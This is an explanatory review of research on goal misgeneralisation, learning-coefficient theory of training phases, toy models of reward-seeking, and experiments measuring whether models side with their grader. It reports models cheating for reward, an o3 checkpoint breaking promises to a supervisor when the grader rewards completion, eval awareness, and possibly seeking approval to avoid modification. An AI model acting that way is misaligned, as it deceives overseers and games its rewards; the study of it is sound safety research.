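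## Why can training settle on a simple goal before the intended one?

A mouse that trains with the cheese always in one corner may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. It can still find its way through a new maze, but it will walk past cheese that lies elsewhere. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from *goal misspecification*, in which the goal people give a model is a poor stand-in for what they want. In this example, the mouse learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

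Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. They trained an agent on levels of the video game CoinRun with a coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles as well as before. An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner likewise went to that corner when the cheese was moved. Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, which each used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

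One formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares describing a policy as an "agent" that pursues a goal with describing it as a "device" that follows a mechanical rule. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new environment but the agent description still explains its behaviour better. This excludes an agent that merely gets stuck.

### When the telling cases are rare

The corner is a *proxy goal*, meaning that it calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most of training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the proxy there can lose a substantial amount of reward. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of training, and training gets within ε of the best average return. They prove that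 if α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can also come within ε of the best average return. For example, a mouse that fails only in the 1% of mazes where the cheese is away from the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that training will produce it.

The same ambiguity can affect honesty. If evaluators' verdicts are always correct during training, an agent earns the same reward for answering honestly as for predicting the verdict. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that the agent may learn to predict the verdict.

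Experiments have differed in the share of training levels that must distinguish the intended goal from the simpler one to prevent this problem. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in 2% of levels. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze experiments, the simulated mouse kept going to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of mazes. When the proxy was a dish usually placed with the cheese, it was enough to separate the two in 1% of mazes.

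A designer can also choose training levels on which the agent has high regret, meaning that its return falls far short of the best achievable. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the mouse trains more on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on every mix of the available levels. Practical versions of this method prevented misgeneralisation in the corner mazes when only 1% of levels distinguished the two goals. The strongest version, which calculated the best achievable return exactly and estimated only the agent's own return, prevented it in every environment at every share of distinguishing levels tested above zero, down to one in 100,000.

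The training program usually has to use the agent's results so far to estimate the best achievable return. This can fail when success is rare, as in the game with keys and chests, because the program underestimates how much better the agent could do. The method also requires a correct reward in the unusual levels that designers are likely to overlook.

### Which goal does an agent learn?

When several goals fit the training data, Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn one that relies on simpler features or brings reward more often. Which features count as simple depends on the network and the task. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

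Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with shape generally mattering more than colour and crosses mattering most. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in 8 × 8 mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then another. They then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, some in a colour or shape it had never seen. The choices were fairly consistent, and a model that gave each object a single score predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of pairs left out of the fitting.

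Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, even those the second lacked. If both objects were red, the agents valued red more and the second object's shape less than they otherwise would have. This is plausibly because going to red things already earned nearly full reward, which left little pressure to learn anything else. Reversing the training order could change the final preferences considerably.

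### Counting the parameters that work

"Simple" needs a definition that applies to a network with millions of parameters. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, provides one. It starts from the fact that many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. For example, a network that multiplies two of its parameters together computes the same thing with 2 and 3 as with 1 and 6. Such a model is *singular*, and counting its parameters overstates its complexity.

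The theory instead measures how much room there is around a solution. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider all nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this set shrinks too, usually according to

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

For some solutions, the formula also has a factor that is a power of log ε. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, or LLC. Each time the tolerance halves, it takes about λ more bits to specify a setting that is good enough. A solution with a low LLC is therefore simple, in the sense that few details have to be right.

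| Loss near the solution | Share of the volume left when ε halves | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² (both parameters matter) | 0.50 | 1 |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | 0.71 | 1/2 |
| w₁² × w₂⁴ (either parameter can cancel the other's effect) | 0.84 | 1/4 |

In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters and a bowl-shaped loss, the LLC is d/2, but in a neural network it can be much lower. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible reparameterization, such as a change in the parameters' units.

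### Trading regret against complexity

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to reinforcement learning. They study an idealised learner that holds a probability distribution over all parameter settings w and updates it as episodes arrive. In supervised learning, Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of w by the probability that w gave to the data, which is exp(−n × average loss). A reward is not a probability, so Elliott and colleagues put regret in the place of loss:

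p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) × exp(−n Gₙ(w))

This is the *generalised posterior*, where φ is the prior, n is the number of episodes, and Gₙ(w) estimates the regret of the policy with parameters w. The episodes come from other policies, typically the agent's earlier ones, so the estimate reweights them. If the actions in an episode had probability 0.25 under the old policy and have probability 0.5 under the new one, the episode counts double.

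How much probability collects around a given solution? The factor exp(−nG) hardly penalises settings whose regret is within about 1/n of the solution's, and the volume of those settings is proportional to n^(−λ). Their total weight is therefore about exp(−nG) × n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of that weight is the *free energy*:

F ≈ nG + λ log n

The learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy. The regret term grows in proportion to n, but the complexity term grows only with its logarithm. A simple policy with higher regret can therefore win at first, and a complex policy with lower regret wins eventually. They are level at the critical number of episodes, where

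n / log n = (difference in LLC) / (difference in regret)

Suppose going to the cheese has an LLC 10 higher than going to the corner and a regret 0.05 lower. Then n / log n is 200, so n is about 1,457.

| Episodes n | Cost of the corner policy's extra regret | Cost of the cheese policy's extra complexity | Policy with more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.00 | 69.08 | Corner, by about 200 million to one |
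| 1,400 | 70.00 | 72.44 | Corner, by about 11.5 to one |
| 1,457 | 72.85 | 72.84 | Neither |
| 1,500 | 75.00 | 73.13 | Cheese, by about 6.5 to one |
| 2,000 | 100.00 | 76.01 | Cheese, by about 26 billion to one |

These odds leave out the prior and other smaller terms. The change is abrupt because the weight depends exponentially on the free energy.

The formula also suggests why it is a problem if few levels distinguish the two policies. If the cheese leaves the corner a tenth as often, the difference in regret falls to 0.005 and, with the same LLCs, the critical number rises to about 19,800. If the cheese never leaves the corner, there is no difference in regret, and the simpler policy keeps its advantage however long training lasts.

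The supervised version of the formula uses loss instead of regret. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a small network in which one solution has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.0687, and another has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. By the same calculation, a Bayesian learner would switch from the first to the second at about 445 examples. The paper proposes that when gradient training jumps from one solution to another, the Bayesian learner makes a corresponding switch.

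### Cheese on an open grid

To test whether real training also moves from simple policies to complex ones, Elliott and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese on an open grid of 11 × 11 squares. The cheese appears on a random square with probability α (the mixing parameter) and otherwise in the top left corner. Reaching the cheese on move T earns γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount rate, so reaching it on the tenth move earns 0.83 at γ = 0.98 and 0.91 at γ = 0.99. The mouse's network has 15 convolutional layers and learns by a basic policy-gradient method. The researchers could calculate the regret exactly because there are only 14,520 possible states.

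With α = 0 the mouse learned only to go to the corner, and with α = 1 it had no reason to favour the corner. At values in between, regret stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The researchers estimated LLCs for 25 networks with different random seeds at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. They chose these settings because most runs then passed through three phases.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
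|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Moves up or left with equal probability, whatever it sees | 28 | 6 |
| Corner | Heads for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The LLC estimate rose sharply whenever regret fell, as predicted. The researchers calculated it by letting the parameters wander under random noise while pulling them back towards their starting point, then multiplying the average increase in regret by 1,000. An estimate of 126 means that the noise raised regret by 0.126 on average.

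Elliott and colleagues showed that the LLC estimate and regret are not linearly related. This matters because noise does less harm to a policy that already performs badly, so the estimate could simply have been an inverse measure of regret. The estimate also fell gradually during the cheese phase in every run, although the policy and its regret hardly changed. The overall size of the network's weights kept growing throughout, so the LLC does not just track weight size either. Training apparently kept simplifying how the network implemented the same policy.

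The length of the phases fits the theory less well. The researchers also trained 14 or 15 networks at each of twelve combinations of α and γ. A higher γ delayed the move from the blind phase to the corner phase, which makes sense because wasted moves then reduce the discounted reward less. At α = 0.6 or 0.7 and γ = 0.99, the mouse skipped the corner phase. A higher α should make leaving the blind phase more worthwhile, but the researchers' fitted formula gives a longer blind phase. At γ = 0.98, it lasts about 850 training steps for α = 0.4 and 1,060 for α = 0.7.

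### Susceptibilities

An LLC is one number for the whole network. The same group looks for structure inside the network in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026). A *susceptibility* measures how the LLC of one part of the network, such as a layer, changes when one starting state becomes slightly more common in training. If two states have different susceptibilities, the network may be handling them differently.

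In the blind phase, the susceptibilities already separated states where moving up and left can reach the cheese from states where it cannot. Elliott and colleagues take this as a sign of latent understanding of the environment, but the separation may only reflect which states can yield reward at that stage.

In the blind phase, about 20 of the states in which the mouse could not reach the cheese stood out from the rest. In these states the cheese is next to the top left corner and the mouse starts along the adjoining wall, so a mouse heading for the corner ends up one step from the cheese. When the researchers removed these states from training, 67% of 100 networks reached the cheese phase, compared with 91% of 105 networks that trained normally. Removing the mirror-image states at the opposite corner had almost no effect, with 89% reaching the cheese phase. A few near misses therefore seem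 to help networks switch from heading for the corner to heading for the cheese.

At the start of the cheese phase, the states formed two clusters, one of states that the corner policy could already solve and one of the rest. The researchers suggested that the network had kept a simple routine for the old cases and added a more complex one for the new. In steering experiments, turning the mouse away from the cheese took a stronger push to the activations for states in the cluster with lower susceptibilities, which supported the idea that the network processes the two clusters differently.

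The evidence that the simple routine is left over from the corner phase is weaker. Networks that skipped the corner phase showed a larger difference in resistance to steering than those that went through it. Similar clusters also appeared in 79% of 101 networks trained with α = 1, whose training never favoured the corner. During the cheese phase, the network became simpler by some measures, with the clusters moving together as the LLC fell, but it remained asymmetrical in its resistance to steering.

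### From the ideal learner to gradient descent

The theorem concerns a Bayesian learner that can shift probability to any region of parameter space, whereas gradient descent moves in small steps from its current position. Elliott and colleagues describe the connection between the two as an open problem. Levine notes that other researchers have derived gradient descent with small random batches as an approximation to a Bayesian update. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) states that there is little reason in advance to expect gradient descent to prefer singular solutions, but finds that a version with added noise is pulled towards them. There is also experimental support from supervised learning, where Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches, which make training noisier, led an image classifier to solutions with lower LLCs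 and better test accuracy.

The theory may predict the order of the phases, but it does not predict their timing. In a rough calculation with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the corner policy's expected return is about 0.37 lower than the cheese policy's, because it misses the cheese in about 71% of the levels where the cheese is placed at random. With the LLC estimates in the table of phases, the formula gives a critical number of about 4,600 episodes. A single training step used 9,600 episodes, yet in the run that Elliott and colleagues present in detail, the mouse was still heading for the corner after 2,000 steps. The critical number also depends on the unit of reward, since multiplying every reward by ten would lower it without changing which policy is best.

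Poor exploration could also explain the long corner phase. A mouse that always goes to the corner seldom finds cheese off its route, and with this training method an episode without reward contributes nothing to the update. The ideal learner avoids this problem because it weighs every possible policy. The effect of removing the near misses fits this explanation at least as well as a trade-off between regret and complexity. The order of training matters too. Shuffling the episodes does not change the generalised posterior, but Brown and Young found that swapping two stages of training could change what an agent valued.

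The theorem's conditions are also restrictive. It requires that no possible episode earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds if actions have deterministic results and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it usually fails when results are random. On the ice where the mouse slips a quarter of the time, its best expected return is 0.75 when the cheese is one step away, but a run without a slip earns 1. For a policy that is only locally optimal, such as going to the corner, the proof needs a further condition on the variance of the regret estimates. It also assumes that the policy depends on the parameters through *analytic* functions, a class of smooth functions that excludes the test network's activation functions. The evidence comes from one small network design on an empty grid, so it does not show that language models learn their goals in this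 way.

Even an exact LLC would not be enough to identify a network's goal, because a mouse trained with the cheese mostly in the bottom right corner should go through a similar corner phase with a similar LLC. To identify each phase, Elliott and colleagues had to compare the mouse's moves with a list of behaviours they had already described.

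## When does reinforcement learning favour reward-seeking?

A designer can separate "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner" by moving the cheese. This kind of remedy may not work for *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader will reward. For a language model in training, the grader is often automatic, such as a program that runs tests on the model's code. Another model may earn the same reward by writing good code without considering the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that adding more varied tasks need not separate the two, because a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates the grader scores well on the new tasks too.

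So which way of reasoning spreads when both earn reward?

### Starting odds

A toy model from the research group Geodesic covers the case of an exact tie. The model's policy is a softmax over a few strategies. At each step, training changes a strategy's logit in proportion to its probability times its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the current average.

Suppose an AI completes a task to be helpful 20% of the time, completes it to please the grader 10% of the time, and fails the other 70%. Success earns 1 and failure 0, so the average reward is 0.3 and both successful strategies have an advantage of 0.7. The helpful strategy's logit rises by 0.14 for every 0.07 the grader-pleasing one gains, so its lead grows. Geodesic prove that the ratio between two equally good strategies keeps rising in favour of the one that began ahead. If they start level, chance in the first few samples can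 decide which one dominates.

In this model, a strategy that earns more reward eventually overtakes one that is more common at the start. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average, because the AI can solve only 80% of the tasks, while a trick that fools the grader always earns 1. If the AI starts with 9% honest attempts, 1% tricks and 90% failures, the honest strategy's logit at first rises seven times as fast as the trick's. Once failures have almost disappeared, the average reward is about 0.8 and only the trick earns clearly more than that, so further training moves the AI towards the trick.

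These strategies have fixed rewards, and there is only one task. Real models get better at a strategy by practising it, and what they learn on one task can change what they do on another.

### Two branches that learn

*Physics of RL* (2026) adds both features. Its toy model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two branches, according to whether the AI reasons about reward. In each training environment, three numbers describe the AI:

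- p, its *propensity* for reward-seeking, which is the probability that it takes that branch.
- s, its reward-seeking skill, which is its expected reward when it does.
- ℓ, its local skill, which is its expected reward when it does not. "Local" suggests habits that work in one environment and may not help in others.

Expected reward is therefore

R = p·s + (1 − p)·ℓ

Each of the three numbers is a sigmoid of an underlying variable that training can move freely, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and s and ℓ depend on x and y in the same way. The following equations are a reconstruction from the post's definitions, with each variable climbing the gradient of expected reward:

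dz/dt = α_z · p(1 − p)(s − ℓ)

dx/dt = α_x · p · s(1 − s)

dy/dt = α_y · (1 − p) · ℓ(1 − ℓ)

Under the first equation, reward-seeking spreads while it earns more than the alternative, and spreads faster when the AI already does it fairly often. Under the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the AI uses it. The α's are *learnabilities*, the speeds at which training changes each quantity. Both skills can reach a perfect score, so an AI in this model can succeed without seeking reward. For example, it could in principle memorise a good action for every situation without having any concept of reward.

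In this example, there is one environment and every learnability is 1. Reward-seeking is rare but works better at first, with p = 0.01, s = 0.6 and ℓ = 0.3.

| Quantity | Starting value | Initial speed of its underlying variable |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity for reward-seeking | 0.01 | 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.003 |
| Reward-seeking skill | 0.6 | 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.002 |
| Local skill | 0.3 | 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.208 |

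Local skill gets 99% of the practice and soon catches up. Solving the equations with s fixed at 0.6, since it barely changes in that time, shows that the propensity has risen only from 1% to 1.008% when local skill reaches 0.6. After that, reward-seeking earns less than the alternative and declines, despite its initial advantage in skill.

*Physics of RL* identifies two ways for reward-seeking to win in a single environment. It can start with higher skill while local skill improves slowly, or it can start with no advantage and improve fast enough to overtake local skill. The second is difficult when reward-seeking is rare. If p, the probability of reward-seeking, is 1%, the reward-seeking branch gets one attempt for every 99 on the other branch, so its skill must improve about 99 times as much per attempt to keep pace.

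### Why variety helps the habit that transfers

When an AI trains in many environments, an update in one can also change its behaviour in the others. In the toy model, the speed at which each variable changes becomes a sum over environments, with coefficients that measure how much each update transfers. Propensity, reward-seeking skill and local skill each have their own coefficients.

Suppose there are N identical environments, and the propensity to think about the grader transfers perfectly between them while skills do not transfer at all. The propensity then receives N updates for each update to local skill in a given environment. The table gives the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to reach half of all attempts before local skill catches up, again starting from skills of 0.6 and 0.3 and holding s fixed.

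| Initial propensity for reward-seeking | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
| 1% | 125 |
| 0.1% | 1,223 |
| 0.01% | 12,175 |

A habit that starts out ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments, because it gets proportionally fewer updates. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern, in which the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on log-log axes. Reward-seeking rises abruptly as environments are added. Starting from 1% of attempts, it reaches 5% with 100 environments, 52% with 125 and almost 100% with 150. Holding s fixed makes these estimates conservative, because in the full model practice also improves the reward-seeking skill, and that improvement may transfer too.

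Variety has no such effect if local skill transfers equally well. In this example, both speeds would then rise N-fold, and training on a thousand environments would give the same result as training on one. The prediction therefore depends on whether the network's thinking about the grader transfers to new tasks better than the alternatives do, which can be measured.

The post also simulates cases where environments differ and transfer weakens as they become less similar. With up to 10,000 environments, reward-seeking again became more common as variety increased, provided that it gave an advantage in skill on average and transferred no worse than local skill.

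*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) provides independent support for the general form of the equations. It derives similar dynamics for *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. The probability of an answer changes in proportion to its current probability multiplied by a sum of contributions from answers to other prompts. A *kernel* determines how strongly an update on one answer affects another. Both the rich-get-richer effect and transfer therefore follow from the training rule. Unlike the toy model's fixed transfer coefficients, the kernel may change at every step.

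### What the toy model leaves out

*Physics of RL* lists several of its own assumptions as strong and unrealistic:

- Local skill and reward-seeking skill develop separately. In practice, an AI that learns to debug code will probably debug better whether or not it is thinking about the grader.
- Transfers from different environments simply add up.
- Every attempt is either reward-seeking or not.
- A single number captures the tendency to seek reward in an environment.

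The first assumption may work against reward-seeking. The post's author expects reward-seeking to win more easily in a variant where local practice also improves the reward-seeking branch, but reward-seeking practice doesn't improve the local branch. The post also assumes that training covers all environments in parallel, though its author reached much the same conclusions with a curriculum of increasing difficulty.

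One reader also wanted the model to include the difficulty of acquiring skills, and noted that this could work for or against reward-seeking. If one general skill replaces thousands of local ones, reward-seeking is easier to acquire and should win from almost any starting point. If reasoning about the grader only helps an AI that already has the local skill, it is an extra skill to learn and should not spread at all. The same reader observed that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. This seriously limits the argument from variety, which favours whatever transfers, including careful reasoning and an honest wish to do what the user asked.

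In the comments, the author said the intended contrast was between acting in ways that earn reward and thinking about the grading process itself. In this sense, a reward-seeker can behave well, for instance by asking what a good grader would reward. Another reader objected that this contrast conflates whether an AI plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something to influence or as fixed. For example, an AI could plan elaborately to raise a user's step count without considering tampering with the counter.

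A third reader liked the idea of learnability but doubted the proposed direction of its effect, since context-specific drives might make the best strategies easier to find. The author proposes testing such questions in small training set-ups where researchers can set the skill gap and the initial propensity, then measure transfer to environments not used in training.

### Measuring the pressure on a trait

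Replicator dynamics, the equations from evolutionary biology that the toy model resembles, give a simple formula for how fast a trait spreads. If a fraction r of attempts have the trait, then

dr/dt = r(1 − r) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Suppose 20% of a model's attempts mention the grader, and these earn an average reward of 0.7 while the others average 0.5. Mentioning the grader then spreads at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032. The formula measures correlation, so the mention need not have caused the extra reward. It may spread because it tends to accompany thorough reasoning, in which case penalising it would not remove the source of the extra reward. The formula also omits transfer, which can spread a trait into environments where it earns no extra reward.

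A theory of traits in real training has to account for such pressures separately. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced such a theory, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). This formal framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they verified it in experiments across training pipelines and models. They want to replace qualitative arguments about why misaligned traits spread with measurements, so that developers can act on the cause.

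*Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, a hypothesis that such measurements could test. Its toy model implies that this could happen even if the total amount of training stays the same. If a developer spreads 100,000 attempts evenly over 10 environments, a skill that is useful in only one of them gets 10,000 attempts of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets 100. A habit that transfers perfectly benefits from all 100,000 attempts in both cases, so adding environments slows the learning of local skills but not of the general habit.

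This is nearly the opposite of the advice that follows from the mouse experiments, in which varied training levels prevented the mouse from learning the wrong goal. Variety removes proxies that fail somewhere in training, but it doesn't remove a skilled reward-seeker, because the grader never detects it failing.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training can have this effect. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure it by changing that belief and observing whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

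The researchers could have put the belief in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. When they tried it with GPT-5.5, it treated the contrast between grader and user as a trap and wrote the code that the user would prefer. Reading the model's reasoning is also unreliable, because a model can act on a belief without stating it. OpenAI notes that models may also use words such as "evaluation" and "training" more or less interchangeably, or go back and forth about which they are in.

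Højmark and colleagues therefore used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks written as if a given claim were true. They used about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents described what an authority rewards or prefers but not how AI models behave, so the model could not simply imitate an example.

Early trials revealed a problem. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. By the same logic, a helpful model that learns what a grader rewards may infer that users want it too. The researchers removed this ambiguity by setting two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature f and that a rival authority D, such as the user or the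 developer, prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f, D wants the opposite) − rate of f (grader wants the opposite, D wants f)

The gap is 1, or 100 percentage points, for a model that always sides with the grader, −1 for one that always sides with the rival, and 0 for one that ignores both. The features were stylistic choices with no correct answer, such as single or double quotation marks.

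To check the method, the researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please the user and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

### Promises kept and broken by o3

The main experiment used checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between two authorities other than the grader changed much less, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to all authorities. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

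A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could complete its task only with that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task completed.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
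|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by almost 70 on the late checkpoint and by about two on the early one. In some cases the model acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning before it chose what the grader favoured.

At baseline, before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed only when the documents stated that the grader rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the baseline, which the researchers attribute to the documents' frequent mention of honesty. Comparing the two sets partly corrects for this effect, because both mention honesty.

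The companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern on a second test, in which the model is penalised unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. It also tests two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. In the gpt-oss-120b version, the gap on one style feature was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 had learned to cheat less thoroughly, and its behaviour changed far less. A model that cheats is not necessarily seeking reward, because it may have learned to skip difficult tests as a fixed habit, without considering what the grader wants.

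Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the documents about one authority might be more persuasive than those about another in ways they did not control. In some environments, the models seldom recalled the implanted belief. The rise over training is harder to attribute to these problems, because every checkpoint learned from comparable documents.

### No effect in Olmo 3

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3 during a course in AI safety. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its RLVR stage. The effect did not replicate.

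The o3 checkpoints all came from within a capabilities-focused run, whereas Olmo 3 went through two other stages before RLVR. These were *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains on example answers, and *direct preference optimisation*, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The difference could matter, because *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* found that these stages affect how often the model says that it is being tested. Such remarks were rare in pretraining, at about 1%. Supervised fine-tuning made them much more common, preference optimisation nearly eliminated them, and RLVR brought them back. In the 32-billion-parameter model, about three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled their frequency.

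RLVR can therefore make a model talk more about being tested without, as far as vigji's experiment could detect, making it side with the grader over the user. The two are separate in principle, since a model may notice a grader and still do what the user asked.

The toy model suggests several reasons why Olmo 3 might not have learned reward-seeking. Its earlier training stages may have left reward-seeking too rare for RLVR to amplify, its RLVR may have been too short or too uniform, or thinking about the grader may have given it no advantage. The measurement may also have failed. Højmark and colleagues expect their method to work best on models with a clear concept of a grader, and a model without one might learn the documents' claims without connecting them to its own situation. One run of each kind is not enough to decide between these explanations. Together, though, the results show that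 reinforcement learning with a program as grader does not always produce a measurable preference for the grader.

### A goal or a conditional disposition?

The o3 results fit a conditional disposition better than a stable goal. The method is designed to detect behaviour that depends on the model's beliefs about the grader, and the researchers treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks. A model could reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training, but follow a sense of what pleases the user in ordinary conversation. The size of the effect varied even between coding evaluations.

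The measure also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification, because both follow the grader while it is watching. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to observe each model when it believes that no grader is present or that the grader no longer has power over it. A model with a stable desire for reward should also be somewhat willing to give up other things for it, across many kinds of task.

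Evidence from inside a network is stronger in one respect, because it does not depend on implanted beliefs. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. So the network was using that representation to earn reward during training, but this does not show what it would pursue elsewhere.

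Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, argues that models adjust their behaviour to the authority they think is judging them, which may partly confine literal-minded compliance to tasks with automatic graders. Puria sketches how one proposed safety measure, removing knowledge about training and grading from the training data, could backfire. Literal-minded compliance would still earn reward, but a model with only a vague concept of automatic graders might no longer associate this behaviour with them, and so might also show it in work that people judge.

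## Can one network be modelled as several agents combined?

A language model might aim to satisfy the grader on coding tasks and the user in conversation. We can describe it as one agent whose aims depend on the situation, or as several agents that share a network. Kenton and colleagues identify two agents in an actor–critic system, but the actor and the critic are separate components by design. Lee and colleagues propose a mathematical theory of subagents that need not occupy separate parts of a network. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a rule combines these distributions into the network's overall distribution.

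### Two ways to combine subagents

Suppose a mouse can eat, sleep or play, and we model its network as two subagents. By itself, the sleepy subagent would eat with probability 0.7, sleep with probability 0.299 and play with probability 0.001. The playful subagent is just as likely to eat, but its probabilities of sleeping and playing are swapped. Lee and colleagues define the utility of an outcome o for subagent i as log Pᵢ(o), the same definition they use for whole networks. Eating therefore has a utility of −0.36 for both subagents. Sleeping has a utility of −1.21 for the sleepy subagent, and playing has a utility of −6.91.

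Each subagent has a weight βᵢ, and the weights add up to one. Lee and colleagues take the weighted average of the utilities, a standard way of combining preferences in economics since John Harsanyi's work in the 1950s. A softmax turns the result back into probabilities:

P(o) = (1/Z) × Πᵢ Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is the *logarithmic pool*. With equal weights, the mouse's probabilities are 0.953 for eating and 0.024 each for sleeping and playing.

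The main alternative is the *linear pool*, which averages the probabilities themselves. It gives 0.7 for eating and 0.15 each for sleeping and playing. A network would behave this way if it picked one subagent at random, with chances equal to the weights, and let that subagent decide alone. A subagent can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero in a logarithmic pool, but not in a linear pool.

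Both rules give the distribution P that is closest on average to the members' distributions Pᵢ, but they use KL divergence in opposite directions to measure closeness. The logarithmic pool minimises the weighted average of KL(P‖Pᵢ), and the linear pool minimises the weighted average of KL(Pᵢ‖P).

Logarithmic pooling suits neural networks because logits are log-probabilities plus a constant. If we average the logits of several networks and apply a softmax, we get the logarithmic pool of their outputs. A single network can combine its components in a similar way. The last layer before the softmax is usually linear, so if its input is a sum of contributions from different components, the logits are too.

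The network adds its components' logits, whereas a logarithmic pool takes a weighted average. Suppose there are only two options, and two components each contribute logits that on their own would give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Added together, they give 0.84 and 0.16. To describe this as a logarithmic pool with equal weights, we have to double each component's logits, which makes each subagent's own probabilities 0.84 and 0.16. Other weights would require other multiples. The network's parameters do not determine the weights, so they do not determine how confident each subagent is either.

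### When does a subagent gain?

Lee and colleagues ask whether a subagent does better, by its own utility, under the pooled distribution than under its own. The *welfare gap* is the difference:

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

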